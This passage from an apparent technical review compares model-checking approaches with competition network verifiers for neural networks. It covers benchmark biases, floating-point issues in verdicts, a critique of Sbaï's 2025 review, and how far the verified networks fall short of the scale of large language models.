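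| Unrolling with MILP (VENMAS) | temporal, up to 10 steps | real | nine networks of 100 ReLUs | proof or counterexample |
| k-induction (whiRL 2.0, on Aurora) | temporal, any length | real | 48 ReLUs | proof for all runs |
| Learned automata | sequences | the network as it runs | LSTMs imitating automata of up to 30 states | real counterexample or statistical bound |
| Boxes of states (MOSAIC) | probability within 7 steps | real | three layers of 64 units | upper bound |
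| Exploring generated text (BEAVER) | probability of an output | the network as it runs | 70 billion parameters | upper and lower bound for one prompt |

For input–output properties, the largest network in the competition has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the largest that FANNet+ or ESBMC handled. CoVeNN handles networks much closer to that size, but it relies on an ordinary network verifier for its proofs.

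BEAVER's network is about 500 times larger still, which is possible because BEAVER only runs the network and doesn't analyze its layers. Its limit is the number of possible texts, not the number of parameters, just as COOL-MC's limit is the number of states. Network size is therefore a poor way to rank methods used to answer different questions.

### What skews the comparison

Several differences favour the network verifiers. They use real arithmetic, while CBMC and ESBMC model every rounding step. Manino and colleagues cite a study in which software verifiers could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms agree for sizes beyond 10 by 10 by 10. In their own benchmark, the software verifiers ran without a graphics processor. Part of that benchmark consists of questions that network verifiers had already answered in the competition, so those tools would score 100% on that part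 by construction.

The competition's participants also choose their own settings and help choose the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24 main-track benchmarks, but some of these are deliberately difficult. For CIFAR-100, the team removed every image that a basic version of its method could verify. Another benchmark has 60 questions sorted by how long α,β-CROWN had needed, including 18 that it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. It settled 38 of the 60 in the competition. FANNet+'s medical data was not filtered in this way, so comparing success rates would understate how well the network verifiers perform.

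The arithmetic also makes some of the competition's verdicts less certain than they look. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues ran the same counterexamples on different hardware and found that some violated the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and can report without proof that a property holds, had 55 wrong answers under exact scoring and 437 with the tolerance, because more of the other tools' counterexamples then counted as valid.

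The collision-avoidance networks are the main benchmark used for both model checking and the other methods. In 2026, three tools answered every question about these networks within 116 seconds per question, while FANNet+ and the older SMT tools had left many unanswered after two hours. But Naseer and colleagues were testing agreement rather than speed, and the 2026 tools had better hardware and several more years of development. The gap therefore reflects progress in bound propagation as much as the performance of model checking.

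### Sbaï's case for model checking

Sbaï's 2025 review, *Model checking deep neural networks*, makes the broadest case for model checking, arguing that it is fully automatic, covers all behaviours and returns a counterexample when a property fails. The review compares it with theorem proving, which usually needs a person to guide it. Model checking has these advantages over theorem proving, but so do SMT and MILP verifiers.

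The review also argues that satisfiability solvers are of limited use because they need access to the weights and a special translation of the network, and cannot adapt to larger networks. But FANNet+, BDD4BNN and ESBMC also need the weights and a translation, and two of them use an SMT solver. Only methods that learn from the network's outputs avoid both requirements. Solver-based tools have also handled far larger networks on input–output properties.

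The review's statement that SMT-based model checking "performs well for large models" also has little support, because the software verifiers could handle few whole networks in NeuroCodeBench. The review also describes FANNet+ as having potential for large-scale verification, but FANNet+ can only refute properties of its largest networks.

Sbaï's claims about the state of the field are better supported. The twelve approaches use so many different models, specification languages and data sets that nobody can compare them properly, so Sbaï calls for common benchmarks and a portable specification language. The network verifiers have had both for years, which probably helped them improve. Sbaï also acknowledges that real networks are often too complex for current methods.

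The strongest case for model checking is verifying a network's behavior over many steps in an environment that responds to its actions, but only one of the twelve approaches, the Racetrack study, includes such an environment. The twelve do not include the work on VerticalCAS and Aurora, which verifies properties that span many steps.

### Compared with language models

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, dates from 2014. Llama-3.3-70B has about 500 times as many parameters, and the largest open language models, with around a trillion, have about 7,000 times as many. These ratios understate the difference in difficulty, because VGG16 is built from simple layers that verifiers handle well, while language models are transformers, which multiply computed values by one another and use exponential functions. Llama-3.3-70B is nearly a million times larger than the networks in the competition's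 benchmark for image transformers, which have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's proposers chose small networks because transformers are hard to verify, and also replaced one kind of layer with a simpler one.

The competition includes a language benchmark, safeNLP, with tasks such as detecting when a user asks a chatbot if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The verifier then checks a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units on every input in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rewording may produce numbers outside the box, where there is no guarantee.
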